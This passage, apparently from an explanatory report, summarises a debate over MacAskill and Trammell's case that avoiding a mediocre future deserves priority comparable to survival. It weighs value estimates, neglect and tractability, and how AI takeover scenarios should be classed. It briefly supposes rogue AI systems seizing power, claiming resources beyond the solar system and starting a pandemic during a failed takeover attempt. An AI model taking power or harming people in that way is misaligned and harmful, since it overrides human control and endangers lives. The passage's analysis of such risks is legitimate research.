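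#### Where a takeover belongs

MacAskill and Trammell count classic AI takeovers as failures to survive, which the debate's definition does not. But they define a future as "near-zero" only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. If the expected human future is worth 10% of the best one and m is 0.3, the AI future is worth 3% of the best, which is 30 times the cut-off. The takeover would then count as survival with low flourishing. It would count as a failure to survive only if m were below about 0.01.

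MacAskill and Trammell acknowledge that some AI takeovers count as survival and others do not, which can be unintuitive. The possibility of aliens complicates this further. If a worthless AI displaced good aliens, it would make the universe much worse, so its effect would be far from zero and the takeover would technically count as survival. They change the baseline in this case because they do not want to win the argument by relabelling work against AI takeover as work on flourishing.

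#### Which worlds need saving

They also argue that preventing a catastrophe may be worth less than it seems. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. On average, F is 10% and the risk is 20%. If people learn that they have just prevented a catastrophe, the odds are 38 to 2 that their world is badly run. Their expected F is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%, so preventing the catastrophe was worth about a fifth of what they would have estimated from the 10% average.

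The correlation could also run the other way. If small amounts of computing power can produce very capable AI, takeover is more likely, but a surviving civilisation could also create more value with the same computers. MacAskill and Trammell think the first effect is probably stronger.

#### How far short the future would fall

The 36-fold figure depends heavily on F being low. In the symposium, MacAskill described a future in which a very large population stays within the solar system for five billion years, with very high well-being and no war. Humanity might be able to reach about 10<sup>22</sup> stars. If value grows in proportion to resources, a civilisation that used them all could be worth more than 10<sup>22</sup> times as much, and the solar-system future would be a near-total failure by comparison. MacAskill finds this very hard to accept. If the value of a future instead has an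 upper limit, he thinks such a society would already be more than halfway to that limit.

Someone who accepts a limit might put F at 80%. If S is also 80%, raising either to 100% would gain the same amount, 0.16. A limit would also change how a takeover ranks. If AI systems took everything outside the solar system but left people free and comfortable within it, the loss might be less than half the value of the best possible future. But Greenblatt's estimate that keeping people alive would take few resources does not show that the AI systems would let them live well.

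### Why the worst risk may not be the first priority

A ranking of badness shows how much is at stake, but not how much an extra dollar or year of work would achieve. MacAskill and Trammell guess that the problem of a mediocre future is about 100 times as large as the problem of not surviving, 10 to 100 times as neglected, and 10 to 100 times as hard to make progress on. Taken literally, the last two guesses roughly cancel out, which makes work on avoiding a mediocre future about 100 times as important as work on survival. MacAskill and Trammell conclude only that it deserves at least comparable priority, because they are least sure about how hard it is to make progress.

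One company or country can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, or pay for research on keeping AI systems under control. Rules about the rights of digital minds or the ownership of other star systems would need wide agreement, perhaps between countries. Several voters in the debate gave tractability as their main reason for favouring work to prevent extinction. Mogensen added that extinction is permanent, whereas later events might undo an improvement in society's values. MacAskill replied that advanced AI could soon make particular values or institutions permanent, which he considers more likely this century than extinction.

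Predictions about neglect are also uncertain. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. On that basis, MacAskill calculates that Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion for a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point in the chance of a catastrophe that kills them all. He does not expect them to pay that much, but he expects spending to rise as the risks become clearer.

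In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered American voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely left AI out of their top two. Work to prevent extinction may therefore stay neglected for longer than MacAskill expects.

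Duties to people alive today also matter, and MacAskill accepts that they generally favour work on survival. In a world of 8.2 billion, lowering the chance of the illustrative pandemic by one percentage point would save about 81 million lives on average, compared with 41 million for the takeover. A government that put its own citizens first would have reason to prefer the pandemic work if both cost the same. If governments had already spent sensibly on protecting the living, the long-term value ratio would be about 0.16 for the pandemic and 1.4 for the takeover, so a donor who cared equally about all generations should fund work on preventing the takeover.

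Greenblatt doubts that the death toll of a takeover should affect most people's plans. He would think a takeover well worth preventing whether he expected it to kill 25% or 90% of people. The death toll matters more for work that could save lives without ultimately preventing a takeover. For example, rogue AI systems might start a pandemic during a failed attempt to seize power, and better defences against disease could then save many people even if a later attempt succeeded. Someone who cares only about who controls the far future would see little value in that work, but it could be the most important protection for people alive at the time.
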